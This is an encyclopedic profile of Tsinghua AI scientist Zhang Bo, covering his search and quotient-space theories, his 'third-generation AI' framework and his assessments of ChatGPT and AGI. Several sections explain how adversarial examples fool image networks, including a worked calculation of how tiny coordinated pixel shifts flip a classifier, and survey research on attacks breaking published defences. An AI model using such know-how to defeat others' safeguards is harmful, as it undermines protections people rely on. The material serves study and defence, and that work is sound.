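# Zhang Bo of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence: career and views on AI's limits and safety

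## From automatic control to leading Tsinghua's AI institute

Zhang Bo (张钹, born 1935) is a Chinese computer scientist who has taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing since 1958 and has worked on artificial intelligence since 1978. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body, and was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence (THUAI). He argues that today's AI is inherently fragile and opaque, and that a "third generation" of AI must combine knowledge with data.

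People in China listen to him partly because of how long he has worked in the field. He advised the state on robotics when it was first investing heavily in the subject, ran a national laboratory, and published with younger researchers who now hold senior posts. In September 2026, aged about 90, he was still giving talks and taking students' questions, including one on how to govern AI.

His career spans two traditions, symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI uses explicit symbols and rules that people write down. A program for finding faults in a machine, for example, might chain together several hundred "if this, then that" rules. A neural network consists of simple, connected numerical units instead of written rules, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right answers on examples. Deep learning means training networks of many layers on large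 amounts of data.

### Into AI by way of control

Zhang entered Tsinghua in 1953 to study electrical engineering. Three years later a national plan called for new specialties there, including computing and automatic control (the design of machines that correct their own behaviour, as a thermostat does). The university formed a new class by taking one student from each of ten electrical engineering classes, and Zhang was one of them. He recalled that the school made the choice and that it affected his whole life. This account comes from the journalist 张 (2026), in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*, a report on Zhang's visit to his old school in Fujian province. Zhang graduated in automatic control in 1958 and stayed on to teach, according to Tsinghua University's *张钹院士简介*, a short official biography.

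Zhang chose to move to AI in 1978, making the decision with his younger brother Zhang Ling, who later headed an AI institute at Anhui University. AI was then a neglected field in China. Zhang told the students that he found automatic control too mature, that he liked subjects nobody could yet state clearly, and that results come from "no man's land". He was about 90 when he gave this account of a choice he made in his early forties, so he may have remembered his motives as clearer than they were.

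From 1980 to 1982 he was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois. International calls cost too much, so the brothers did their research by airmail, writing small on thin paper to save postage. A letter and its reply took 20 days.

Their early papers are about search. A program looking for a route or a proof can represent its options as a tree, in which every choice opens further choices. The standard method, called A*, always extends the partial path with the lowest estimated total cost, but when the estimates are poor it can visit a large part of the tree. Zhang and Zhang (1985), in *A New Heuristic Search Technique*, added statistical inference to A*. Roughly, the program treats the estimates from a branch as a statistical sample and uses them to infer whether the branch probably contains the goal. Zhang and Zhang showed that on a uniform tree, where every node has the same number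 of branches, the method finds the goal with probability one and the average work grows as N ln N, where N is the depth of the goal.

With two branches at each node and a goal 20 levels down, the bottom level alone has 2^20 nodes, a little over a million, while 20 × ln 20 is about 60. (The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 60 is not a literal count of steps.) But the result holds for an idealised tree, and the statistics can help only where the estimates differ between good and bad branches. A companion paper, *A Weighted Technique in Heuristic Search* (Zhang and Zhang, 1985), describes a search weighted towards the most promising path. On the same kind of tree, this search takes polynomial time, while A* may take exponential time.

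张 credits the brothers with several international "firsts" for scholars from China but doesn't list them. The conference records support a more modest claim. dblp's *8th IJCAI 1983*, a contents list for that year's main international AI conference, includes a three-page paper by the two brothers on statistical inference in search. It also includes a paper on the logic of knowledge by Xiwen Ma and Weide Guo. A third paper in the volume, "AI Research in China: A Review", by Jiang Xinsong, Song Guoning and Chen Yu, implies that others in China were already working on AI. A year later the brothers had a ten-page paper at the European conference, listed in dblp's *6th ECAI 1984*. That could be a first of some kind for researchers based in China, but the list gives names without employers, so this can't be confirmed from it. It is safer to call Zhang "one of the first" in the country to study AI,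 as Du (2024) does in a video for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN.

### Laboratory, state programme and prizes

Back at Tsinghua, Zhang helped build the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems and directed it from 1990 to 1996, according to the university's English-language profile, *ZHANG Bo*. He also sat on the robotics expert group of the "863" programme, the state high-technology plan named for its launch in March 1986. The Academy elected him in 1995.

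His publications from these years show that he was working on neural networks well before they became the dominant approach to AI. In 1992 and 1995 he and his brother published mathematical analyses of the PLN network, an early design whose units work like small lookup tables, including one on how hard such a network is to train. They also proposed a "constructive" learning method, which builds a network to fit the data instead of adjusting the weights of a fixed one. By 2007 he was writing about statistical machine learning with Zhu Jun.

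Zhang's prizes include the ICL European Artificial Intelligence Prize and third-class national awards for natural science and technological progress. His larger honours came late. He received an honorary doctorate from the University of Hamburg in 2011, the China Computer Federation's lifetime achievement award in 2014, and the top prize in China's Wu Wenjun awards for AI in 2019.

### Quotient spaces

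Tsinghua University credits Zhang chiefly with a theory of how to solve a large problem by first solving a less detailed version of it. AI researchers already knew how to make a rough plan first and fill in the detail later. In a 1992 book, *Theory and Applications of Problem Solving*, Zhang and his brother explained mathematically when this method is reliable and how much work it saves.

In this theory, a problem is a triple (X, f, T). X is a set of points, f gives each point its attributes, and T is the structure that relates the points to one another, such as a network of roads. To coarsen the problem, one picks an equivalence relation on X, a rule that puts every point into exactly one group. Each group becomes a single point of a new set [X], called the quotient set. The attributes [f] of a group summarise those of its members. In the new structure [T], which is derived from T, two groups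 are neighbours if some member of one is a neighbour of some member of the other.

One useful guarantee follows almost at once. Suppose a route exists between two points in the detailed problem. Replace every point on it by the group it belongs to. Each step of the route now either stays inside a group or crosses between neighbouring groups, so what remains is a route in the coarse problem. A fine solution therefore always implies a coarse one, and, turning this round, if the coarse problem has no solution then neither has the fine one. (In the general version T is a topology, and the argument rests on the fact that a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets.)

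On a map with 10,000 points, divided into 100 regions of 100 points each, a direct search for a route may have to examine all 10,000 points. Working in two stages, the program first searches the 100 regions. If it finds a route through five of them, it then searches only the 500 points inside those five. The total is about 600 items, or 6% of 10,000. If there is no route through the regions, the program can stop after the first 100.

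A route on the coarse map does not guarantee a route on the detailed one. A region may have a road in on its western side and a road out on its eastern side, with an unbridged river between them. The region looks passable on the coarse map, and only the detailed search shows that it is not. The program then has to go back and try another chain of regions, which means examining perhaps another 600 items. It could fail 15 times, succeed on the 16th attempt, and still examine fewer than 10,000 items in total. If every region is connected inside, any route on the coarse map can be filled in.

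How well this works depends heavily on who draws the regions and how. With four regions of 2,500 points each, a route through two of them would still leave about 5,000 points to search. Ten thousand regions of one point each would be the original problem. Drawing the coarse map also takes work, which is worthwhile when the same map is used for many searches. The summary of each region's attributes also needs care. If a lorry needs four metres of clearance under bridges and the map records each region's average clearance, a region averaging 3.8 metres would be ruled out even if it contained a suitable road, and the guarantee would be lost. Recording the highest clearance in each region preserves the guarantee.

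The brothers extended the theory with fuzzy sets in 2005, where a point can belong to a group to some degree, and with tolerance relations in 2009, which allow groups to overlap. Unlike with a large neural network trained on raw data, the quality of the answer in every version depends on a structure that somebody has supplied, and a person can follow why the program ruled an option out.

### The Institute for Artificial Intelligence

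Tsinghua founded THUAI on 28 June 2018. Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018) reported the founding that day from a Tsinghua–Google symposium in Beijing. China Daily's *AI education booms as China cultivates talent* (2018), published the following Wednesday, also dated it to "Thursday". Zhang became dean at about 83. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chaired the academic committee.

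The institute was to work on the basic theory of AI, bring disciplines together and help turn research into products. Its partners included Google, Tencent, the search company Sogou and a robotics company. Qiu Yong, then Tsinghua's president, argued that AI still lacked a fundamental theoretical framework and that universities were the right place to look for one, a view close to Zhang's own. Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, pointed out that other Chinese universities already had specialist AI departments or institutes, even though Tsinghua led the country in AI research and was second in the world in one ranking of computer science departments.

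THUAI works partly through research centres. The one closest to Zhang's concerns is the Center for Fundamental Theories, led by Zhu Jun. Technology Times reported that, at the centre's opening, Zhang announced that Tsinghua would step up basic research on third-generation AI, which he said its researchers had been discussing since 2014. Zhu promised a relaxed academic environment and an annual open international meeting. He said progress on fundamental theory could be "explosive and trail-blazing" but was hard to forecast.

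Zhang later moved from dean to honorary dean, but the exact date is unclear. A Tsinghua University profile that mentions his 2019 prize still calls him director, and he held the honorary title by July 2023. Du used that title in October 2024, as does an undated speaker biography from the World Robot Conference. Neither names a successor, so it is unclear who, if anyone, took over as dean.

In April 2024, on its 113th anniversary, Tsinghua University announced a College of AI with much the same ambitions as THUAI. The College is devoted to the "core foundational theories and architectures of AI" and to joining AI with other disciplines, and it is meant to train top talent as well as do research. Its head is Yao, who chaired THUAI's academic committee. THUAI seems to have survived the change, at least in name, since Zhang was still its honorary director six months later. It is less clear how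 the two divide the work on theory, and with Yao in charge, the College looks like Tsinghua's main focus now.

THUAI is also separate from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), though their names are similar and both founders are named Zhang. Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, founded AIR in 2020. The Institute for AI Industry Research (2022) gives its mission as using AI to upgrade industry and move society forward, and it recruited senior people from Microsoft and Alibaba. One of AIR's principal researchers, Nie Zaiqing, wrote papers with Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun in 2007 and 2008.

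### RealAI

Zhang's ideas are also used commercially by RealAI, a Beijing company that sells protection for AI systems and against their misuse. Its main platform covers attacks on AI models and defences against them, the detection of deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound), and "privacy computing", which lets organisations analyse data without exposing it. China Daily describes the platform as based on Zhang's theory of third-generation AI, with technical support from Tsinghua, and reports customers in government, finance and critical infrastructure. The same description calls the technology "world-leading", but a buyer can learn little from this promotional language about how well the defences work.

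Zhang is reputedly RealAI's chief scientist, though China Daily mentions no post. Whatever his formal position, when he says that deep learning is insecure at its root, he is describing a problem that RealAI offers to fix, using his theory as a selling point. That connection is a reason to look for evidence from people with no stake in the answer. It doesn't mean he is wrong, and he had spent decades on the theory of AI before RealAI had anything to sell.

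## Why he thinks deep learning is fragile, and what he proposed instead

Zhang set out his position most fully in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, a 2020 review he wrote with Zhu Jun and the Tsinghua computer vision researcher Su Hang. They argue that symbolic AI and deep learning each imitate only one side of the human mind. They want to combine the two to get AI that is explainable (people can understand why it gave an output) and robust (its outputs stay correct when someone alters the input).

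### Three generations

Zhang's first generation is symbolic AI, which uses knowledge, algorithms and computing power. His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its builders extracted rules from 700,000 games between masters, and had masters play against the program while they tuned some 6,000 parameters in the function that scores positions. The machine could examine 200 million positions a second. People can follow this kind of reasoning because people supplied the symbols. But chess players can see the whole board, while most human decisions involve missing information. People also have to write the knowledge down, and the three researchers compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

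In the second generation, deep learning, data takes the place of knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned by playing itself on the order of 100 million times. By the paper's estimate, people have played only about 30 million worthwhile games in the history of Go. In 2015, a deep network working from raw pixels reached an error rate of 3.57% on a standard image test, compared with 5.1% for people.

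The third generation would use all four ingredients: knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. 张 reported that Zhang gave the same list to school students in September 2026.

Zhang probably developed the framework between 2014 and 2017, and the full technical argument came in 2020. China Daily traced the Tsinghua discussions to 2014, when, according to the 2020 paper, the defects of deep learning were becoming apparent. The Chinese outlet Daxiang Caiju (2026), in *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉*, says that Zhang proposed the framework in 2015, but gives no document from that year. The 2020 paper also cites a 2017 essay by Zhang on AI "in the post-deep learning era".

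Others were making similar arguments at the time. Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017) argued in *Challenges and opportunities*, a review from Zhejiang University, that combining data-driven learning with human common sense could make AI explainable, more robust and more general. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the American psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about deep learning and concluded that it needed to be combined with other techniques to reach human-level AI. Zhang's contribution was less the idea of combining deep learning with other methods than a plan for doing so.

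### The diagnosis

Zhang, Zhu and Su start from what learning theory guarantees. Suppose there is a true function f that assigns the right label to every image. A network with adjustable weights θ gives a family of candidate functions f_θ, and training picks the member with the smallest average error on the data D:

f* = arg min E_D[ l(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and l a measure of how far the network's answer is from y. According to the paper, f* approaches the true f as the data grow, provided that three assumptions hold:

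1. The choice of the family and of the error measure does not depend on the data.
2. The number of samples is very large, tending to infinity.
3. The samples are complete and free of noise.

Deep networks can approximate practically any function, so the family will contain one close to f. The three researchers think this is why deep learning works so well on large, clean datasets.

Real data violate the third assumption because they always contain gaps and errors. The network's design then matters a great deal, because a network that is too simple misses the pattern and one that is too complex also fits the noise. Engineers can limit how much noise a network fits, but one trained on poor data will still do badly on new cases.

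The paper gives opacity as another cause of fragility. A deep network finds fragments that recur in its training images, but these may not be parts that mean something to a person, such as a leg or a tail. Nobody can easily check which fragments the network relies on.

Two demonstrations from the team's research show the problem. In one, a well-known image network, Inception v3, correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. The team then added a change too faint for a person to notice, and the network classified the picture as a dog with 99.99% confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

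The other concerns a single unit deep inside the VGG-16 network. The unit responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head, and the network relied on that patch to recognise birds. Adversarial examples showing people, a beer bottle and a horse contained similar patches, so the unit responded to them too and the network classified the images as birds. One photograph and one unit can't show how common such errors are, but they do show that a network can be highly confident and still wrong.

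### How invisible changes add up

A linear classifier, one of the simplest neural networks, shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get a score s, then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s).

An image might consist of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each with a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 in the score for "mountain". If the score is +1, the probability of "mountain" is 73%. Shifting one number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but shifting all 10,000 this way reduces it by 2. The score then drops from +1 to −1 and the probability from 73% to 27%, although each number has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

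Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail when somebody chooses the direction of every shift. Zhang, Zhu and Su report a similar difference in deep networks, where filters that remove ordinary random noise work poorly on adversarial noise, whose effect can grow from layer to layer.

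This arithmetic isn't part of their argument but follows an explanation that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists it among several rival explanations.

It does expose a gap in the paper's diagnosis. Learning theory's guarantee covers average error, but an attacker looks for inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data. A network could correctly label every photograph ever taken and still mislabel the altered photograph of the Alps. To prevent this, "complete" data would have to cover the altered images as well. If a photograph consists of 10,000 numbers and each can move up or down by 0.01, it has 2^10,000 altered versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Zhang is right that collecting more photographs will not solve this. But the problem may be that networks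 are trained for low average error, and changing that objective would not require symbols.

### Three designs for the third generation

The design closest to Zhang's original idea is the dual-space model. One space handles perception and holds vectors, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a sound. The other handles reasoning with symbols. The system must "raise" what it perceives from vectors to symbols, guided by stored knowledge. To recognise a dog, it would first find legs, a head and a tail, and then combine them into "dog". A photograph of the Alps has none of these parts, so a slight change to the image should not make the system classify it as a dog.

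In older symbolic programs, people assign the symbols' meanings, which the machine cannot access. Zhang, Zhu and Su want the machine to acquire basic concepts through its own senses. Some concepts, such as eating and sleeping, would also require experience of acting in the world, so they include reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. For reasoning, they draw on Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson turned text equivalent to 200 million pages into structured knowledge and scored about 100 candidate answers to each question against the evidence.

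The team had begun work on perception. It trained a six-layer network on pictures of faces, cars, elephants and birds against simple backgrounds, with a rule that only a few units should be active at once. Units in the output layer came to respond to the outline of a whole object, which is closer to a concept than a patch of a bird's head is. But the researchers said the method captured only part of the meaning and could not separate wholes from parts and sub-parts, so it did not produce symbols.

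The paper also leaves a difficulty unresolved. The design uses a neural network to find the legs and the tail, so the reliability of its symbolic layer is limited by that of the network, which an attacker can also try to fool. If an attack fools each of three part-detectors 90% of the time, independently of one another, it will fool all three 73% of the time. That is a modest improvement, and an attacker who targets all three together may do better.

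The single-space model keeps everything in vectors and tries to repair deep learning from within. Words become vectors too, placed so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. This allows a network to process text and images together at speed, at the price of losing some of the words' meaning. Knowledge can enter through the training objective. In one of the team's methods, the network minimises

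L = −log p(y | x, h) + λ L_I(φ(x), s)

where the first part penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises internal features φ(x) that do not fit the human-readable topics s that the team extracted from accompanying text. The number λ sets how much the second part counts. The resulting features are easier for a person to interpret. The team also built tools for explaining finished networks, for example by isolating the few channels that matter most to a decision. Zhang, Zhu and Su concede that such an explanation, imposed after training, may not match what really happens inside the network.

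The team's best results on robustness also came from the single-space approach. One was a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before the classifier receives it. The team trained it to make the classifier's upper layers respond as they would to the clean image, not just to make the pixels look right. It won the defence track of an international competition in 2017 and another contest in Las Vegas in 2018. A second method trains several networks together so that they agree on the correct label but assign different probabilities to the wrong labels. This makes it harder for one disturbance to mislead all of them.

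The team had weaker results with a system it built to answer multiple-choice textbook questions using a diagram and a passage. One question, with three possible answers, was how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust. Zhang, Zhu and Su write that the system did only slightly better on such questions than random guessing, which with three options would be right about one time in three. They also write that most defences against attack rest on trial and error, and that new attacks soon defeat many of them.

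Finally, the triple-space model combines the other two. It connects raw perceptual vectors, vectors that carry some meaning, and symbols, with information passing in both directions. Zhang, Zhu and Su argue that researchers should pursue both approaches, because nobody knows enough about the brain to be sure that the dual-space model will work, and nobody knows how far deep learning can be improved. This is sensible advice for a research programme, but the model is hard to test as a theory because they also count a sufficiently improved deep network as progress towards the third generation. They report no experiment on the combined model.

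### Does fragility call for symbols?

Later research strongly supports Zhang's view that the problem persists. Salvatore and colleagues write that after a decade of work neural networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision". Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call even robustness to small, bounded changes "largely unsolved". They think large language models make the problem worse, because an attacker can type anything and people disagree about which outputs count as harmful, whereas an attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a limit on how much it may change the image.

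Later research also supports the admission about defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks got past over 50 published defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that robustness tests often have flaws that make them unreliable, and a weak test makes a defence look better than it is. Anyone buying protection from a company such as RealAI therefore has good reason to ask who has tried to break it.

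Adding training data yields diminishing gains in robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Robustness rose only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so roughly each tenfold increase gave the same small gain. The tests used visible changes, such as altered colours and covered areas, so they do not measure robustness to invisible changes like the one that caused a picture of the Alps to be classified as a dog.

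None of this shows that networks are fragile because they lack symbols. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They looked at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with over 90% confidence, and estimated its dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong to the set. For images made of 3,072 numbers, natural photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10, while the network's set had a dimension of about 3,060. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change to almost any image can make the network classify it as a "cat". That network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them after they were altered to fool it.

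The pattern also held for CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images. The set of images that CLIP matched to a meaningful phrase had at least as many dimensions as the set it matched to gibberish.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. So training and design make a real difference to robustness, even without symbols. But even the best network remained far from human perception, and the correlation doesn't prove that lowering the sets' dimension would solve the problem. Training could also help in the linear example. If it drove all but 100 of the 10,000 weights to zero, the same attack would move the score by 0.02 instead of 2, though the classifier might then be less accurate on ordinary images.

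One established remedy is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on altered images with their correct labels as well as on typical images. The English version of the review, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023), *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, adds references to this method, including a variant by Zhang's co-authors and their colleagues. For image classifiers, researchers have also devised certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against changes below a set size. Rando and colleagues see little hope of anything similar for language models, because nobody can define the changes such a defence would have to cover.

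Human vision shows that robust perception is possible, but not that it depends on symbols. The evidence so far supports the claim that ordinary training on more data will not make networks robust, which is narrower than Zhang's claim. It is still unknown whether better training could make them robust. The 2020 paper does not show a symbolic system succeeding where deep networks fail.

### Networks with symbolic checkers

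Zhang's case for combining the two traditions looks much stronger in mathematics. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker, an ordinary symbolic program, then checks the steps and accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker accepts it, the theorem holds, even though the network that wrote the proof may be opaque and error-prone.

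This arrangement can make a reliable system out of an unreliable network. Suppose a network finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the checker can identify a correct proof. With photographs, 300 attempts would be of little use, because no program has an exact rule for deciding whether a set of pixels shows a dog.

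*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) links AI's rapid progress in mathematics to symbolic verification, and its progress in programming to automatic tests that run the code. In both fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The paper presents these links as background and does not test them, but they fit how these systems work. Computer-checked AI proofs are good evidence that a neural network combined with a symbolic program can be more reliable than the network alone.

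They are weaker evidence for the dual-space model as Zhang, Zhu and Su describe it. In their design, symbols develop from perception and make the machine's own understanding sounder. A proof checker is separate from the network and checks its output. It applies rules that people wrote, and it understands the meaning of a theorem no more than the chess program understood the meaning of a king. It also doesn't make the network robust. A small change in the wording of a problem might still make the network fail, though the system would then produce no proof instead of a false one. People must also make sure that the formal statement matches what they intended. These limits matter less in mathematics than they would in a car that has to recognise a pedestrian. According to Technology Times, Zhang said in 2019 that AI must become more robust and comprehensible for safety-critical uses of this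 sort.

### Did the framework shape today's language models?

Daxiang Caiju makes the larger claim that Zhang's framework deeply influenced many of today's large models and is a core principle of AI theory. It cites no technical source. Its evidence is a lineage of teachers and students at Tsinghua that leads from Zhang to the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of language models. Zhang is linked to the next professor in that lineage, Sun Maosong, only by their belonging to the same department.

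Language models resemble the single-space model, since they turn words into vectors and do all their processing in that vector space. But Zhang, Zhu and Su took this technique from earlier work, citing 2013 and 2014 papers on word vectors, and the builders of language models could have used the same papers without reading Zhang. Without a technical report that credits a design choice to his framework, the claim that it influenced language models is unproven.

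## How he judged ChatGPT and the models that followed

In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, Zhang seems to have thought that deep learning had little room left to improve. That May, the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper, published an interview with him under a headline that described the technology as close to its ceiling. China Money Network's *Next 10 Years China Artificial Intelligence*, an industry report that cites the interview, quotes him calling AI's weaknesses "fundamental and rooted in its method".

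An editor may have written the headline, but 看看新闻Knews, a Chinese news outlet that interviewed Zhang while he was dean of THUAI, attributes the same view to him. It reported that he expected AI to make little further progress outside speech recognition, image recognition and Go.

Such pessimism was common in China at the time. According to the World Economic Forum's *10 expert predictions for the next decade in Chinese AI* (2019), investors had made 131 venture deals in Chinese AI by mid-June 2019, worth $5.6 billion, compared with 496 deals worth $15.7 billion in all of 2018. Even doubled to cover a full year, the 2019 figures would have been well below those for 2018. The forecast was still wrong, because neural networks went on to hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

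### The school song and the "sparks" of AGI

Zhang gave his first full verdict on ChatGPT in July 2023, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Wenhui Daily (2023), in *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革*, reported that he had asked ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua's school song and that it had made them up. He typed in the correct words, but when he asked several more times, it still invented them. The newspaper dates his first attempt to a year earlier, when ChatGPT was still in the laboratory, so either he had early access or the date is imprecise.

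Part of the explanation may be that chatting with a model does not change its weights. The model can use a correction only while the text remains in the conversation, and a new conversation starts without it. The newspaper doesn't report whether Zhang asked again in the same conversation or in a new one. If it was the same one, ignoring his correction was a worse failure.

He nevertheless saw "sparks" of AGI in ChatGPT, for two reasons. It behaved like a person in conversation, which is what behaviourists had wanted from AI. It also handled many tasks across open domains, while earlier systems each did a single task in a limited domain. He called this a major breakthrough and a step towards AGI, but not AGI itself, because ChatGPT had succeeded only with language.

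Zhang thought the shift to general models would transform industry, since companies could build products on them. He also thought it might finally let researchers develop a general theory of AI, which they could hardly do while every program was tied to its own domain.

### Three advances and three defects

He credited ChatGPT's success to word embeddings, the transformer, and learning by predicting the next word.

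Word embeddings are the word vectors that the single-space model also uses. Suppose that in a small collection of texts "coffee" occurs 8 times near "drink", 6 times near "cup" and never near "engine". Its list is then (8, 6, 0). The list for "tea" might be (9, 5, 0) and the list for "car" (0, 1, 9). A standard measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists, is 0.99 for coffee and tea but only 0.07 for coffee and car. Raw counts for a whole language would make very long lists, mostly of zeros, so programs learn shorter lists that keep most of the pattern.

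The transformer is a network design based on attention, which lets each word draw on other words according to their relevance. In "the dog ignored the ball because it was tired", the network needs to link "it" to "dog". It gives every word j a relevance score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

w_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

If "dog" scores 3 and "ball" scores 1, "dog" gets 88% of the weight and "ball" gets 12%, ignoring the other words. The network's updated representation of "it" then comes mostly from "dog".

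A network can learn to predict the next word from unlabelled text, because the text contains the answers. The network gives each possible next word a probability p, and training reduces the penalty −ln p for the word that follows. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave that word a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance.

Zhang said that with these advances, machines had begun to treat text as knowledge and not just as data. All three were already available when he saw a ceiling in 2019, since even the transformer dates from 2017. He seems to have underestimated how far existing methods would go with bigger networks and more text.

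He also named three defects in ChatGPT: it inevitably makes errors, its output depends heavily on the prompt, and it does not detect its errors, so it is hard to correct.

The training method helps to explain all three. It rewards probable continuations, whether or not they are true. The probable words for a famous poem are usually right, because the poem appears many times in the training data. For a university song that seldom appears there, the probable words may be those of a typical school song. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so changing its wording can alter every probability that follows. The training objective also doesn't directly reward the model for marking its guesses as guesses.

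Zhang compared generative AI to a magic box whose developers could not explain where its abilities came from. He said that understanding what happens inside it would provide the "golden key" to further progress.

### A definition of AGI

By October 2024 Zhang was looking beyond text, and in a CGTN video by Du he argued for embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot's. A companion video by Du covered his ideas for overcoming China's shortage of computing power. The shortage was still acute in January 2026, when Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100 (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

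Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and the AI company Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January. According to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), executives there argued that chatbots were reaching their limits and the industry should turn to agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Zhang gave the closing talk. A rough English transcript appears in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026).

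He argued that language models rest on an incomplete definition of meaning. The definition comes from the linguist J. R. Firth, and it defines a word by the words that frequently occur around it. (The transcript has "contributing" words, probably because the Chinese terms for "co-occurring" and "contributing" sound the same.) More data and longer texts bring a model closer to the relations this definition captures. But philosophers have seven or eight rival accounts of meaning and science has none, so in Zhang's view even a very large model remains an approximation.

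He derived five lasting deficiencies from this and listed them without much explanation. They concern reference (the link between a word and the thing it names), true knowledge and causality, pragmatics (what a speaker means beyond the literal words), words whose meaning shifts with context, and closed-loop behaviour (presumably acting, observing the result and adjusting).

The argument doesn't show that these limits are permanent. People also speak without a scientific definition of meaning. Attention, which Zhang counts as a breakthrough, gives a word a different representation in each context, so shifting meanings seem to be the weakest item on his list. Developers no longer train models on text alone, and a model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the result is working in a closed loop.

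Zhang then turned to AGI. He dismissed a definition he attributed to Elon Musk, that machines will do over 70% of human tasks at human level or better, because nobody could test it. He proposed five abilities instead:

1. Understanding text, images, sound and video together, with events matched correctly in time and space.
2. Learning while in use, in a way that people can control.
3. Reasoning that others can verify, along with planning and acting over long periods.
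4. Reflecting on its own answers, with confidence that matches its accuracy.
5. Generalising to new kinds of task, including rare cases unlike the training data.

This is more useful than a percentage of all human tasks, since it tells researchers what to work on. But it isn't yet the "executable and verifiable" definition he wanted. He set no pass marks, so two people could test the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. His standard has also changed. In 2023 he asked whether a machine behaved like a person across many domains, and by 2026 he was asking whether people could check and control what it did.

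Large models did change his mind about whether his students should start businesses. He told the summit that he used to oppose it, but now thinks the best of them should.

### Second generation or third?

Zhang's praise for language models is hard to reconcile with his theory of three generations. In his 2023 speech, he said that China had still to develop the third generation, which had to be safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable. A chatbot that invents a school song doesn't meet that standard. But in September 2026 he told students that large models combine knowledge with data and are not simply big data, according to 张. He prescribes the same combination for the third generation, so ChatGPT would seem to qualify by that criterion alone.

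The difficulty goes back to the 2020 review, in which Zhang, Zhu and Su defined the third generation of AI by both its method and its results, explainability and robustness. If language models do combine knowledge and data, then a system can use that method without being explainable or robust.

He also uses "knowledge" in two senses. A symbolic program could store the words of the school song as a database entry. Anyone could read the entry and correct it once, and every later answer would use the correction. A language model spreads what it has learned about the song across a huge number of weights that also serve many other purposes. The model learned from text that contains knowledge, but it doesn't store that knowledge in the form that made first-generation AI easy to inspect.

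A language model by itself therefore fits better in the second generation, as a deep network trained on unusually rich data. Systems built around a language model are better candidates for the third generation. If the model looks up the song in a database or submits a proof to a checker, the system combines a neural network with explicit knowledge or rules.

Many others share Zhang's doubt that language models are enough. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents what it calls a chorus of senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on such models as the only path to AGI.

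### Errors, prompts and confidence in 2026

Hallucination has persisted through several generations of models. 张寿林 (2026), in *中国工程院院士邓中翰*, reported in October that Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, still regarded it as a basic problem, along with opacity. Deng proposes a remedy close to Zhang's, in which conventional processors apply human rules and constraints alongside the chips that run the neural network. But Deng leads the project that develops such chips, and he gave no error rates to show how much the rules help.

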